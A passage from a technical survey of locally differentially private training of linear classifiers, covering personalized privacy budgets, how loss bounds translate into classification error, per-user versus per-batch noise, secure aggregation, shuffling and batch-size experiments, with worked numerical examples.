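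That search is awkward under local privacy because every trial value of c₂ requires another training run, which needs either new patients or more of everyone's privacy budget. A server without public data for tuning would do better to use V, which is known exactly.

The results also provide little evidence about strong privacy. At ε = 10, a report can be 22,000 times as likely under one record as under another, so the "clean" patients had almost no formal protection. The plots show objective values, not classification errors.

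### A separate ε for each person

Personalized local differential privacy lets each person have a different privacy level. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026) describes a version in which the server offers a list of levels and each person picks one. Shi and colleagues' one-pass algorithm allows any εᵢ, but its step sizes do not depend on εᵢ. Their error bounds use the largest noise variance of any participant, which is determined by the smallest εᵢ. A single person with ε = 0.01 among 60,000 people with ε = 1 would raise the bound by a factor of nearly 10,000.

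The true effect is far smaller. Each report has about the same influence on the averaged iterate, so the effect depends on the average noise variance, which this person would raise by only 17%. A simulation by Shi and colleagues supports this. They drew each person's μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, uniformly from between 1 and 2, and the error was between those for μ = 1 and μ = 2. The average noise variance in that simulation is the same as if everyone had μ = 1.41. Ideal weights would reduce it by only 14%, so adjusting the step sizes is worthwhile mainly when privacy levels differ widely.

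Weighting by ε² can also bias the classifier. If a fifth of the population chooses ε = 0.5 and the rest choose ε = 2, the first group's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 1.5%. This causes no bias if the choice of ε is unrelated to the data, as *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* assumes. But people with a stigmatized illness may well choose stronger privacy, and the classifier would then mostly reflect everyone else's data.

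A similar problem arises with a trusted trainer. One method adds the same noise for everyone but clips the gradients of people with small privacy budgets to a shorter length, which reduces those people's influence on the model. *INO-SGD* (2026) tries to correct the resulting imbalance in how well the model serves different data owners.

A trusted party also has less to gain from people who accept weak privacy. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (2023) shows that the best weight for a person's data stops rising once their ε passes a saturation point. Under the paper's formula, if 1,000 people have ε = 0.1 and one more person accepts a much larger value, the best estimate is the same as if that person had chosen ε = 0.18. The trusted party can therefore give that person the extra privacy without losing accuracy.

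Recent work on federated learning is mostly about how to organize training when privacy budgets differ. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) groups participants by budget, because standard methods impose the strictest level on everyone. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) takes privacy levels into account when selecting participants. *IntraShuffler* (2026) points out that weighting updates by ε conflicts with anonymity, because the server must know each update's privacy level and so cannot simply mix all the updates together to hide who sent them.

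### How much a mixture can gain

In the extreme case, some of the data needs no privacy at all, perhaps because volunteers provided it. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, prove that in the worst case, and up to a constant factor, the server can do no better than either train on the public examples alone or treat all n examples as private. Training on the public examples alone is better once there are more than about nε²/d of them, the effective sample size. With 60,000 people, 15 weights and ε = 1, about 4,000 public examples are as useful as the whole private data set, if constants are ignored.

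When estimating a mean, combining data with different privacy levels reduces the error by only a constant factor. If two independent estimates have squared errors A and B, their best weighted average has an error of AB/(A + B), which is at least half the smaller of A and B. The same limit applies when two hospitals combine their estimates, and the gain is largest when both are equally informative.

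Lowy and colleagues also give a one-pass algorithm that randomizes only the private gradients. Its bound on the excess risk is roughly √(share of private data) times the bound for treating all data as private. With a tenth of the data public, the bound is only 5% lower, because the algorithm uses the same step size for public and private examples.

### When patients trust their own hospital

In Song and colleagues' model, each hospital randomizes every patient's gradient separately. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, argue that this is stricter than necessary, since patients already trust their hospital with their records. They require only that the messages a hospital sends satisfy differential privacy for each of its patients, with a small δ. Each hospital can still choose its own ε. A hospital can also average many gradients before adding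 noise, so one noise vector protects all the patients in the average.

For N similar hospitals with n patients each and the same ε, the privacy part of the excess risk falls from √d/(ε√(nN)) to √d/(εn√N), ignoring constants and logarithms. With two hospitals of 30,000 patients each, 15 weights and ε = 1, this part falls from 0.016 to 0.00009. The error from having only 60,000 patients is about 0.004, so privacy would add almost nothing to the total error.

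## From the privacy parameter to classification error

The bounds so far concern the weights and the loss, but people who use a classifier mostly care how often it is wrong. Privacy noise affects the classification error less directly than the loss. The increase in error depends largely on how many people's data points lie close to the boundary between the two labels.

### What a bound on the loss guarantees

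Among people with the same features, a share η has the label +1. The best possible classifier gives this group its majority label. A classifier that gives it the minority label has an error rate on the group that is higher by |2η − 1|.

Under the logistic loss, a score on the wrong side of zero costs the group at least log 2 on average, which is the loss at a score of exactly zero. The lowest average loss the group can have is its entropy, −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η). This is below log 2 by at least (2η − 1)²/2. Averaging over all groups gives

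excess classification error ≤ √(2 · excess logistic risk)

Under the hinge loss, the average at a score of zero is 1 and the lowest possible average is 1 − |2η − 1|, so the square root disappears:

excess classification error ≤ excess hinge risk

In both inequalities, the excess is relative to the best classifier of any kind, not just the best linear one. The two coincide for the logistic loss if the logistic model is correct and there is no regularization. They usually differ for the hinge loss, because the ideal score jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary, while a linear score is continuous.

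The square root makes the logistic guarantee weak. An excess logistic risk of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra error, and limiting the extra error to one point requires an excess risk of 0.00005. The guarantee improves if few groups are evenly split. If at least 70% of every group has the same label, the excess error is at most five times the excess logistic risk, so an excess risk of 0.02 allows at most 10 points of extra error.

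### Only the direction of the weights matters

Doubling every weight changes the loss but none of the predicted labels, and the same is true of the weight inflation that clipping can cause. Noise causes new mistakes only when it turns the weight vector far enough to put someone on the other side of the boundary.

Suppose training without noise gives the weights (4, 0), and privacy noise changes them to (4, 2). In one population, half the people labelled +1 have the features (0.8, 0.6) and half have (0.8, −0.6). In another, the two halves have (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995). In both populations, people labelled −1 have the same features with the signs reversed.

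| | Wide margin, (0.8, ±0.6) | Narrow margin, (0.1, ±0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss with weights (4, 0) | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Logistic loss with weights (4, 2) | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Classification error with weights (4, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Classification error with weights (4, 2) | 0% | 50% |

The loss rises by 70 to 80% in both populations, but the classifier makes mistakes only in the narrow one. The second weight could move by up to 5.3 before it changed a label in the wide population, compared with 0.4 in the narrow one. For small ε the typical error in a weight is proportional to 1/ε, so ε could be about 13 times smaller in the wide population than in the narrow one before a typical error changed a label.

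Regression has no such tolerance. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that a linear regression on 16 features with Laplace noise had a root-mean-square error of 4.4 at ε = 2, 8.8 at ε = 1 and 17.6 at ε = 0.5, doubling each time ε halved. Without noise, the error was 0.07.

Real populations contain people at every distance from the boundary. We can estimate the classification error for such a population by changing the length of the true weights to 2 in the earlier logistic example, which has 60,000 people, 15 independent features of +1 or −1 and half-sphere sampling. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2, and even the best classifier mislabels about 22% of people. The covariance formula for the averaged iterate gives the spread of the trained weights. If we treat the scores as normally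 distributed, this spread implies a classification error of roughly 24% at ε = 2, 27% at ε = 1 and 34% at ε = 0.5.

The general inequality gives a much looser bound. With features scaled to length 1, the true weights have length 7.7, and the excess-risk bound at ε = 1 is 0.33. The square-root formula turns this into a bound of 81 percentage points on the extra error, which is too large to be informative.

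When the noise is weak, the excess error in this example is proportional to the squared error of the weights. Turning the boundary by a small angle changes the predicted labels of a share of people proportional to that angle. These people are close to the boundary, where labels are nearly evenly split, so each changed prediction adds an expected error that is also proportional to the angle. The excess error is therefore inversely proportional to the effective sample size, and for small ε, halving ε quadruples the excess error. Under stronger noise, the excess error rises more slowly, because a classifier that points in a random direction is wrong only half the time.

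### Measured accuracy at different values of ε

Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained logistic regression and support vector machines to predict whether a person's income was above the mean, using census records of 4 million people from Brazil and 4 million from Mexico. Turning categories such as gender into binary features produced 90 features for Brazil and 94 for Mexico.

They compared four ways to randomize the gradient. One added Laplace noise to every coordinate with a privacy parameter of ε/d, and one was the mechanism of Duchi and colleagues that returns a random corner of a cube. The other two were their own piecewise mechanism and a hybrid based on it, in which the device picks a few coordinates at random, reports only those and scales them up to compensate. Laplace noise caused by far the most classification errors, and the piecewise and hybrid mechanisms caused the fewest. For the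 support vector machine on the Brazilian data, the error of these two mechanisms was close to the non-private error at ε = 2 and above.

The piecewise mechanism benefits from most gradient entries being close to zero. At ε = 1, its variance for an entry of exactly zero is 3.7, compared with 4.7 for a two-valued report, although its worst-case variance is higher, at 5.2.

The corner mechanism needs a correction before anyone uses it as a baseline. Nguyễn, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *Collecting and Analyzing Data from Smart Device Users with Local Differential Privacy*, found that the published version violates the privacy guarantee when the number of coordinates is even. With two coordinates, one report can be 3e^ε times as likely under one record as under another. Changing the probability of choosing the near half of the cube's corners restores the guarantee.

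Wang, Xiao and colleagues observed that, as ε grows, classification error falls more slowly than the error of estimated means. They attribute this to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which weakens the link between accurate gradients and an accurate model. A simpler explanation is that most of the classification errors would occur even without privacy noise. Each of their cross-validation runs trained on 3.6 million people. For that many people, with 90 independent features and each person sending a two-valued report on one random coordinate, the estimate above gives an excess error of about 6 percentage points at ε = 0.5, 2 points at ε = 1 and less than 1 point at ε = 2. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, the noise variance falls by 90%, but if the non-private error is 22%, the total error falls by less than a fifth. The estimate also agrees with their result for the support vector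 machine.

The estimate agrees less well with a second study of the Brazilian and Mexican censuses. *Locally Differentially Private Data Collection and Analysis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used the relaxed guarantee with δ and encoded the records in 42 and 85 features. It compared two new mechanisms with Balle and Wang's optimized Gaussian mechanism for ε from 0.1 to 10. Both made fewer mistakes than the Gaussian mechanism at every ε, and their error approached the non-private level at ε = 5 and above. For 4 million people and 42 independent features, the estimate already puts the error within half a point of the non-private level at ε = 1.

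The improvement was probably slower partly because census features are far from independent. Rare categories and overlapping questions leave the loss nearly flat in some directions, which is where the noise moves the weights furthest. The relaxed guarantee made almost no difference, because at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 it reduces the magnitude of a single-coordinate report by about one part in a million.

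In a more recent experiment, Shi and colleagues used the synthetic insurance records from their regression test to sort people into three classes of medical charges, with 800,000 people for training and 200,000 for testing. They trained a three-class version of logistic regression on 11 features with Gaussian noise, and averaged the results over 50 random orders of the training data. Both the loss and the accuracy approached those of training without privacy.

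The effective sample size explains why. The model has about 36 weights, so the noise variance at μ = 1 is around 144. By the excess-risk bound, data from 800,000 people is then equivalent to about 5,500 unperturbed examples, which is still plenty for 36 weights. But as in the regression test, μ = 1 is weak privacy, because δ would have to be 0.127 at ε = 1.

The convergence rates were also a poor guide to the experiment's results at moderate sample sizes. The last iterate had a lower loss than the averaged iterate, and it did best when the step size shrank as t^(−1/3), a schedule for which the theory gives the last iterate no useful rate.

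*Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) adds Laplace noise to the inputs instead of the gradients. Logistic regression reached an accuracy of 63.2% at ε = 0.5 and 83.6% at ε = 10, and exceeded 80% only at ε = 5 and above. If the excess error were proportional to 1/ε², a curve through the two end points would give 82% at ε = 2, but the measured accuracy was below 80%. Part of the gap may arise because the error at ε = 0.5 was already close to that of guessing, where this proportionality no longer holds, and bias from the noisy inputs may also contribute.

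At small ε, a single private classifier may be worse than guessing. *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (2026) builds many weak classifiers, inverts those that appear to be wrong more than half the time, and averages the results. Inverting a classifier with 30% accuracy raises its accuracy to 70%. Over 500 repetitions on two sensitive data sets, the combined classifier made fewer mistakes than its competitors, especially at small ε.

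The procedure must measure the accuracy of each of 30 classifiers privately, using a separate group of 60 people for each. If those people answer by randomized response at ε = 1, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 50% is 14 percentage points. The procedure can therefore reliably invert only classifiers that are clearly bad, and must rely on averaging to reduce the remaining error.

| Experiment | Data | Where the noise goes | Result |
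|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Census records, 4 million people per country, 90 and 94 features | Gradients | Close to non-private from ε = 2 (support vector machine, Brazil) |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | The same two countries, 42 and 85 features | Gradients | Close to non-private from ε = 5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Insurance records, 800,000 people, 11 features, three classes | Gradients | Accuracy approaches the non-private level |
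| *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* | Healthcare setting | Inputs | 63.2% correct at ε = 0.5, 83.6% at ε = 10 |

The gradient experiments broadly follow the effective-sample-size rule. With hundreds of thousands or millions of people and fewer than a hundred features, moderate privacy reduces accuracy only slightly. But the experiments don't confirm the rule's exact form. The two census studies differ in the ε at which privacy stops mattering, and the one with fewer features needed a larger ε, when under the rule it should have needed a smaller one. Differences in encoding, mechanism and training settings evidently matter as much as the ratio nε²/d.

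### When the boundary can have any shape

The rule also depends on the classifier being linear. Berrett and Butucea (2019), in *Classification under local differential privacy*, removed this assumption and studied the classification error directly, without a surrogate such as the logistic loss. They asked how small the worst-case excess error can be with the best choice of privacy mechanism and classifier, where the excess is measured against the best classifier of any shape.

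The method lays a grid over the feature space. Half of the people make a list marking which grid points they are close to. The others make the same kind of list if their label is 1 and a list of zeros if it is 0. Everyone adds Laplace noise to every entry of their list before sending it to the server. To classify a new person, the server finds the nearest grid point and checks whether more than half of the people around that point seem to have the label 1.

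Because of the noise, a finer grid requires many more people. If the points are a distance h apart, a cell contains a share of people proportional to h^d, so the useful signal there is about nh^d. Without privacy, only the people in the cell contribute random error, about √(nh^d). With privacy, all n people add noise to every cell, because a report must not reveal where its sender is, and the error is about √n/ε. The server therefore needs nε²h^(2d) to be large, whereas a large nh^d would be enough without privacy.

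Two further numbers describe the problem. The smoothness β, between 0 and 1, limits how abruptly η can change with the features. The margin exponent γ limits how many people have evenly split labels: the share with η within t of 1/2 (but not exactly 1/2) is at most a constant times t^γ. For ε up to 1 and βγ ≤ d, Berrett and Butucea proved that the smallest worst-case excess error is of order

(nε²)^(−β(1 + γ)/(2β + 2d))

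compared with n^(−β(1 + γ)/(2β + d)) when the server has the original data.

Here privacy changes the exponent of n in the excess error, whereas for linear classifiers it divides the effective sample size by a factor that does not depend on n. With two features and β = γ = 1, the excess error falls as (nε²)^(−1/3) with privacy and as n^(−1/2) without it. The effective sample size therefore becomes a smaller fraction of n as n grows. If constants are ignored, 60,000 private reports at ε = 1 are equivalent to about 1,500 unperturbed examples, or 2.6% of their number, and six million are equivalent to about 33,000, or 0.6%.

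The grid method becomes impractical with 15 features, because halving the excess error takes about 360 times as many people without privacy and 65,000 times as many with it. A linear classifier needs only about twice as many once the noise is weak, as in the estimate above. But it converges to the best linear boundary, which may be much worse than the best boundary overall. The grid method approaches the lowest possible error for any distribution if h shrinks slowly enough.

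The lower bound also covers protocols in which each question depends on earlier reports. The grid method uses a single round and still attains the optimal rate, so interaction can improve the result by at most a constant factor. In contrast, interaction can exponentially reduce the number of people needed to learn large-margin linear classifiers. Interaction helps less here because the boundary is allowed to bend anywhere, so early reports from one region are of little use in deciding where to look in another.

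### Using fewer dimensions

Since the effective sample size is nε²/d, reducing the number of features d should help. Nguyễn and colleagues do this with a random projection. The server draws an r × d matrix P, whose entries are each 1/d or −1/d with equal probability, and sends it to everyone. Each device replaces its features x with Px and computes a gradient with r entries instead of d. For the same ε and number of people, the noise in each entry of an averaged gradient then falls from order √(d log d) to order √(r log r).

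The projection also discards information. Suppose the features vary equally in all directions and the server keeps r random directions out of d. On average, the projection keeps only a fraction r/d of the squared length of the best weight vector. Going from 90 dimensions to 20 puts the best weight vector available after projection about 62 degrees from the best one overall, so the two classifiers disagree on about a third of the population before any privacy noise is added.

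In this case the reduction in noise never makes up for the lost signal. Let q be the noise variance per direction without projection, divided by the squared length of the best weights. Suppose also that the device takes full advantage of the shorter projected features by scaling its noise down with them. With half-sphere sampling, the squared cosine of the angle between the trained and the best weights is then roughly

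(r/d) / (1 + rq)

This grows with r, so keeping all the dimensions is best. But when the noise is very strong, dropping some of them reduces accuracy only slightly.

Dimension reduction can help when the useful information lies in a few directions or when the margins are wide. A random projection to r dimensions changes the cosine between two vectors by about 1/√r, which is 0.22 for r = 20. In the two-population example, the cosine between the weights and a person's features is 0.8 in the wide-margin population and 0.1 in the narrow-margin one. A projection to 20 dimensions would therefore usually preserve the labels in populations like the wide-margin one but not the narrow-margin one.

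Nguyễn and colleagues tested the projection with r = 20 on census records from 9 million people in the United States (85 features) and 4 million in Brazil (95 features). It brought the error of private linear regression close to the non-private level, whereas private training without it gave unsatisfactory results. They used the projection only for linear regression, not for logistic regression or support vector machines.

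The gain in regression may come partly from smaller features as well as from the lower dimension. Dividing by d keeps every projected feature between −1 and 1, but it also makes most of them very small. For the United States data, a feature vector has a length of up to 9.2 before the projection and typically about 0.5 after it. The same error in the weights therefore changes a predicted income much less. A classifier would not benefit from smaller features in the same way, because their scale does not affect the labels it predicts.

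## How averaging a batch reduces the noise, and who adds it

A server can also reduce the noise by averaging the gradients of b people before it updates the weights. How much this helps depends on who adds the noise. If each person adds their own, the average has noise variance V/b. If somebody sums the true gradients and then adds a single noise vector, the average has noise variance V/b² at the same ε.

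### One noise vector per person or one per batch

With per-user noise, each of the b people in a batch adds an independent noise vector with mean zero and expected squared length V. The vectors are uncorrelated, so their sum has expected squared length bV. Averaging divides the sum by b and its squared length by b², so the noise in the average has expected squared length V/b.

Per-batch noise is added to the sum of the true gradients. Replacing one person's record changes only that person's gradient, so the sum moves by at most 2, however large the batch is. A single noise vector with variance V therefore hides one person's gradient in the sum as well as it would hide that gradient alone. Dividing the noisy sum by the batch size b reduces the noise variance to V/b².

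With 15 weights, ε = 1 and radial noise, V is 960. In a batch of 10, the averaged noise has variance 96 and typical length 9.8 if it is added per user, or variance 9.6 and typical length 3.1 if it is added per batch. By comparison, the average gradient has length at most 1.

| Batch size | Per-user noise, V/b | Typical length | Per-batch noise, V/b² | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 31 | 960 | 31 |
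| 10 | 96 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 19 | 4.4 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00096 | 0.03 |

The noise shrinks to the length of the longest possible gradient at b = 960 in the per-user case and at b = 31 in the per-batch case.

Per-user and per-batch noise also differ over a whole pass through the data. With 60,000 people and batches of 10, the server makes 6,000 updates. Under per-user noise, the mean of the noise over these updates has an expected squared length of 96/6,000 = 0.016, the same as without batches. Under per-batch noise, it is 0.0016.

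A better randomizer can reduce the difference. With half-sphere sampling, the average of ten separately randomized gradients has a noise variance of about 10.6, close to the 9.6 of a single radial noise vector. But half-sphere sampling would not help someone who holds the true sum, because it hides every possible change to its input, not only the small change that one person can cause. The noise variance of the average would therefore stay at about 106 for any batch size.

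### The 2013 algorithm and its privacy theorem

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate used per-batch noise in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Differentially Private Updates* (2013). Their mini-batch update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(λwₜ + (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1/b) Zₜ)

where the sum runs over the batch and Zₜ is a fresh vector of radial noise. They prove that the whole training run satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if no gradient is longer than 1, the batches do not overlap, and the starting weights do not depend on the data.

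The proof is the same as the earlier one for one report per person, except that each batch's noisy sum replaces the single report. If Ana's record changes, only her batch's true sum changes, and by at most 2, so the density of the batch's noisy sum changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The batch size does not appear in the theorem, so a larger batch reduces the noise without weakening the guarantee. In the same paper's experiments, moderate batches improved the results considerably.

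The theorem guarantees privacy against anyone who sees the weights, but not against whoever computes the sum. That party receives b unperturbed gradients, and even one of these can reveal a person's features exactly. The problem does not arise at b = 1, because Ana's own device can add the noise.

### When a batch with one noise vector is local

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate call their setting local because the learning algorithm sees the data only through noisy gradients. The word fits if one hospital holds all b records in a batch, since the hospital can sum the gradients, add the noise and send only the result to an untrusted server. If the records are on ten strangers' phones, somebody would have to collect the raw gradients, and the guarantee would be central differential privacy applied to one batch at a time, rather than local.

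Lowy and Razaviyayn call the hospital version inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is an organization that holds many people's records. When M hospitals each send the noisy average of K patients' gradients, each message has a noise variance of V/K², so the server's average has a noise variance of V/(MK²). For a total batch of b = MK, this equals MV/b². A batch of ten from two hospitals would have a noise variance of 19.2, compared with 9.6 for one hospital and 96 for ten separate people.

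In their later paper on two hospitals, Song and colleagues add separate noise to each patient's gradient, so the privacy noise in a batch has variance 4(d² + d)/(ε²b), which is V/b. With 54 features, ε = 1 and batches of 50, the variance is 238, compared with 4.8 for the 2013 algorithm at the same settings.

### Secure aggregation

Ten participants can use secure aggregation to come close to per-batch noise without showing anyone their gradients. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum of the participants' values. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes a common version based on masks. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to their value, the other subtracts it, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit.

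For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100. Ana and Ben share the mask 40, Ana and Cara share 85, and Ben and Cara share 23. Ana sends 7 + 40 + 85 = 132, which wraps to 32. Ben sends 12 − 40 + 23, which wraps to 95, and Cara sends 5 − 85 − 23, which wraps to 97. Each message looks random to the server, but the three add up to 224, which wraps to the correct total of 24.

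The masks do not make the total private. Someone who knew Ben's and Cara's numbers could subtract them from the total and find Ana's. Each participant therefore also adds a share of the noise needed to protect the total. If b people each add independent Gaussian noise with variance V/b, the noise in the sum has variance V and the noise in the average has variance V/b².

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, adapt this idea to masks, which require whole numbers. Each device does the following:

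1. It clips its gradient and divides it by the spacing of a fine grid.
2. It applies a random rotation that everyone shares. This spreads the gradient evenly over its entries, so that large entries are less likely to wrap around.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise.
4. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only whole-number values, and passes the result to the secure aggregation protocol.

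The server then reverses the rotation and the scaling. The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, but the difference is tiny. For two of them with variance 3, the log-probabilities differ by less than 10⁻¹². Kairouz and colleagues proved that the error matches that of a trusted party up to a constant factor. In their 2021 experiments, 16 bits per entry were enough to nearly match the accuracy of Gaussian noise added centrally.

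Each person's own noise is too weak to protect them well. If ten people's combined noise gives their sum an ε of 1 (with δ = 0.00001), one person's noisy gradient would have an ε of about 3.6 if the server saw it without its mask. With 100 people, that ε would be about 14. The participants must therefore trust the cryptography and each other. If five of the ten leave out their noise or disclose it to the server, ε for the others rises from 1 to about 1.5.

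*FastSecAgg* (2020) gives a typical guarantee for the cryptographic part. If everyone follows the protocol, a server that colludes with up to a fixed number of participants learns only the sum of the others' values. Kairouz and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of having all participants generate the same noise vector from a shared secret, because any one of them could subtract the noise from the published sum.

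Capano and colleagues note that such systems can satisfy only the relaxed guarantee with a positive δ, because the masks rely on computational hardness, but the extra failure probability is negligible, at around 2⁻¹²⁸. Most of the 22 research proposals they classify use noise shares because each participant can draw a share locally. None has several servers jointly draw one noise vector for the gradients under encryption, probably because of the computation required. Google combines masks and noise to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph.

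### Shuffling

Another approach hides who sent which report. Each person randomizes their own gradient with a parameter ε₀, and a separate service, the shuffler, puts the reports in random order before the server sees them. The server learns less about Ana than ε₀ alone would allow, because it doesn't know which report is hers. Encryption keeps the shuffler from reading the reports.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020) measure this gain in *Hiding Among the Clones*. Suppose the server wants to know which of two records belongs to Ana. Local privacy keeps the reports from different records similar, so the server may treat every other person as someone who, with probability e^(−ε₀), answers exactly as if they had one of Ana's two possible records. In a batch of 1,000 with ε₀ = 1, about 370 people are such "clones". Ana's report changes the count for each record by at most one, and random variation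 in the counts hides that change.

Their theorem states that the shuffled reports of b people satisfy the relaxed guarantee with

ε ≤ log(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ log(4/δ)/b) + 8e^ε₀/b))

provided that ε₀ is at most log(b/(16 log(2/δ))). With δ = 0.00001, ε₀ = 1 and a batch of 1,000, ε falls to 0.53.

A batch of 10 is too small to benefit. At ε₀ = 1, the theorem requires at least 531 people. In a batch of 10, the chance that nobody else provides a clone is 1.6%, far larger than δ. Feldman and colleagues also found numerical evidence that the gain disappears when b·e^(−ε₀) is small compared with log(1/δ), so a better proof would probably not help such small batches. For larger batches, their software computes tighter values than the formula, and *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) refines the analysis.

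While ε₀ stays below 1, ε is roughly proportional to ε₀/√b. People could then raise ε₀ by a factor of √b, which would cut V by a factor of b and match per-batch noise up to a logarithmic factor. But above 1, ε grows exponentially with ε₀. For a batch of 10,000 and a target of ε = 1, the formula gives a maximum ε₀ of about 3.6. This reduces V from 960 to 72, a factor of 13, whereas per-batch noise would reduce the variance of the average by a factor of 10,000.

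This limit comes partly from sending only one message per person. In *Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (2020), the squared error of a sum of single numbers grows as b^(1/3) with one shuffled message per person and as b under local privacy, but stays constant when a trusted party adds the noise. Sending several shuffled messages per person can close the gap with the trusted party. *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model* (2024) proves that, for vectors, an unbiased protocol with the best possible error needs at least on the order of min(bε², d)/log b messages per person. If constants are ignored, that is only a few messages for 15 weights but a great many for a large neural network. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that training with a shuffler can reach the same excess risk as training with a trusted server, up to logarithmic factors.

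The theorem of Feldman and colleagues also covers people who answer one after another in a random order. The privacy gain then depends on the size of the whole population instead of one batch. With 60,000 people and a target of ε = 1, each person could use an ε₀ of about 5.35. But the server must not know who answers when, which is hard to arrange if the server contacts people. If the order leaks, each person has only the guarantee given by ε₀, and at 5.35 a report can be 210 times as likely under one record as under another.

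| Arrangement | Noise variance of the average | Whom people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each person randomizes alone | V/b | Nobody else |
| A hospital adds one vector for its b patients | V/b² | Their own hospital |
| The server adds one vector | V/b² | The server |
| Secure aggregation with noise shares | About V/b², with Gaussian noise | Enough other participants, and the cryptography |
| Shuffling, one message each | Between V/b and V/b² in large batches | The shuffler, and enough other participants |

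### How many people make an acceptable gradient

When each person randomizes their own gradient, a batch must be large before its average estimates the true gradient well. Nguyễn et al. and Wang et al. both give a group size on the order of d log d/ε² people.

Nguyễn and colleagues limit each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1. In the mechanism they use, a device picks one of the d entries at random, reports either +dk or −dk for it, and reports zero for the rest, where k = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). Each entry is non-zero in only 1/d of the reports, so its variance is at most (1/d)(dk)² = dk². For small ε, k is about 2/ε, so the average over b people has a standard deviation of about 2√d/(ε√b) in each entry.

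The rule limits the largest error among the d entries. The chance that a roughly normal error exceeds s standard deviations falls approximately as e^(−s²/2), so among d entries the largest error is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations. Its size is therefore of order

√(d log d)/(ε√b)

To keep this below a constant, b must be at least of order d log d/ε². With 15 weights, the rule gives 41 people at ε = 1 and 162 at ε = 0.5. With 90 features, as in the Brazilian census data, it gives 405 at ε = 1.

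These figures leave out the constants, which matter here. With 15 weights and ε = 1, the variance dk² is 70, so averaging over a group of 41 leaves a standard deviation of 1.3 in each entry, more than the largest value an entry can have. A group needs about 600 people to keep all 15 errors below 1 with 95% probability. The piecewise mechanism of Wang and colleagues lowers the variance to 55 for entries near zero, which reduces the group to about 480. Even an error of 1 is large if the gradient has length 1, because its entries are then typically around 0.26.

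With radial per-batch noise, the typical length of the noise falls to 1 when the batch size b reaches √V, or about 2d/ε. Halving ε doubles the required batch size with per-batch noise but quadruples it with per-user noise.

Large groups make training faster because everyone in a group can answer at the same time. If each exchange takes one second, training on 60,000 people takes almost 17 hours one person at a time, but less than two minutes in groups of 600. Groups of that size allow only 100 updates, though, and Nguyễn and colleagues warn that training with so few updates may end before the weights are good.

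## What experiments with batch size found

Researchers have varied the batch size b in private training since 2013, mostly with per-batch noise or a trusted party that holds all the data. They have rarely done so with noise that each person adds alone, as in local privacy.

### The 2013 experiments

Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate tested their 2013 algorithm with logistic regression at ε = 1. They made one pass over the data with batches of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and repeated the training with 20 random orders of the examples. They used three data sets:

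- MNIST in 15 dimensions, with the same task as in the later tests with two hospitals (the digit 1 against all others)
- KDDCup99, with 50,000 records of network connections in 9 dimensions, where it had to tell attacks from normal traffic
- a synthetic set of 10,000 points in 5 dimensions

With a batch size of 1, the objective value in the private runs kept jumping. With a batch size of 10 on MNIST and 5 on KDDCup99, it was about the same as without privacy. The noise at these batch sizes was still large, with a typical length of 3.1 on MNIST and 3.8 on KDDCup99, while no gradient of the loss is longer than 1. Training could still succeed because the errors partly cancelled over 6,000 updates on MNIST and 10,000 on KDDCup99.

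Increasing the batch size b further did not always help. With a step size of 1/√t, where t counts the updates, the final objective became worse again at large b. With 10/√t, it worsened less. At b = 50, MNIST allows only 1,200 updates, and the 1/√t steps add up to about 69, compared with 490 at b = 1. The 10/√t steps add up to about 690 at b = 50. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate did not tune the step size for each b, so the best batch size in their plots is best only for a given schedule.

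The plots show the objective rather than the classification error. The error depends only on the direction of the weights, so the plots may exaggerate how badly the classifier did at b = 1. The MNIST task also has an easy baseline. A classifier that always answers "not a 1" is wrong only on the images that show a 1, which are about 11% of the total.

These experiments added noise once per batch. If each person instead added the same kind of noise to their own gradient, reaching the noise levels at which private training matched non-private training would require batches of 100 on MNIST and 25 on KDDCup99. One pass through the data would then allow only 600 updates on MNIST and 2,000 on KDDCup99.

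### A rerun on other data

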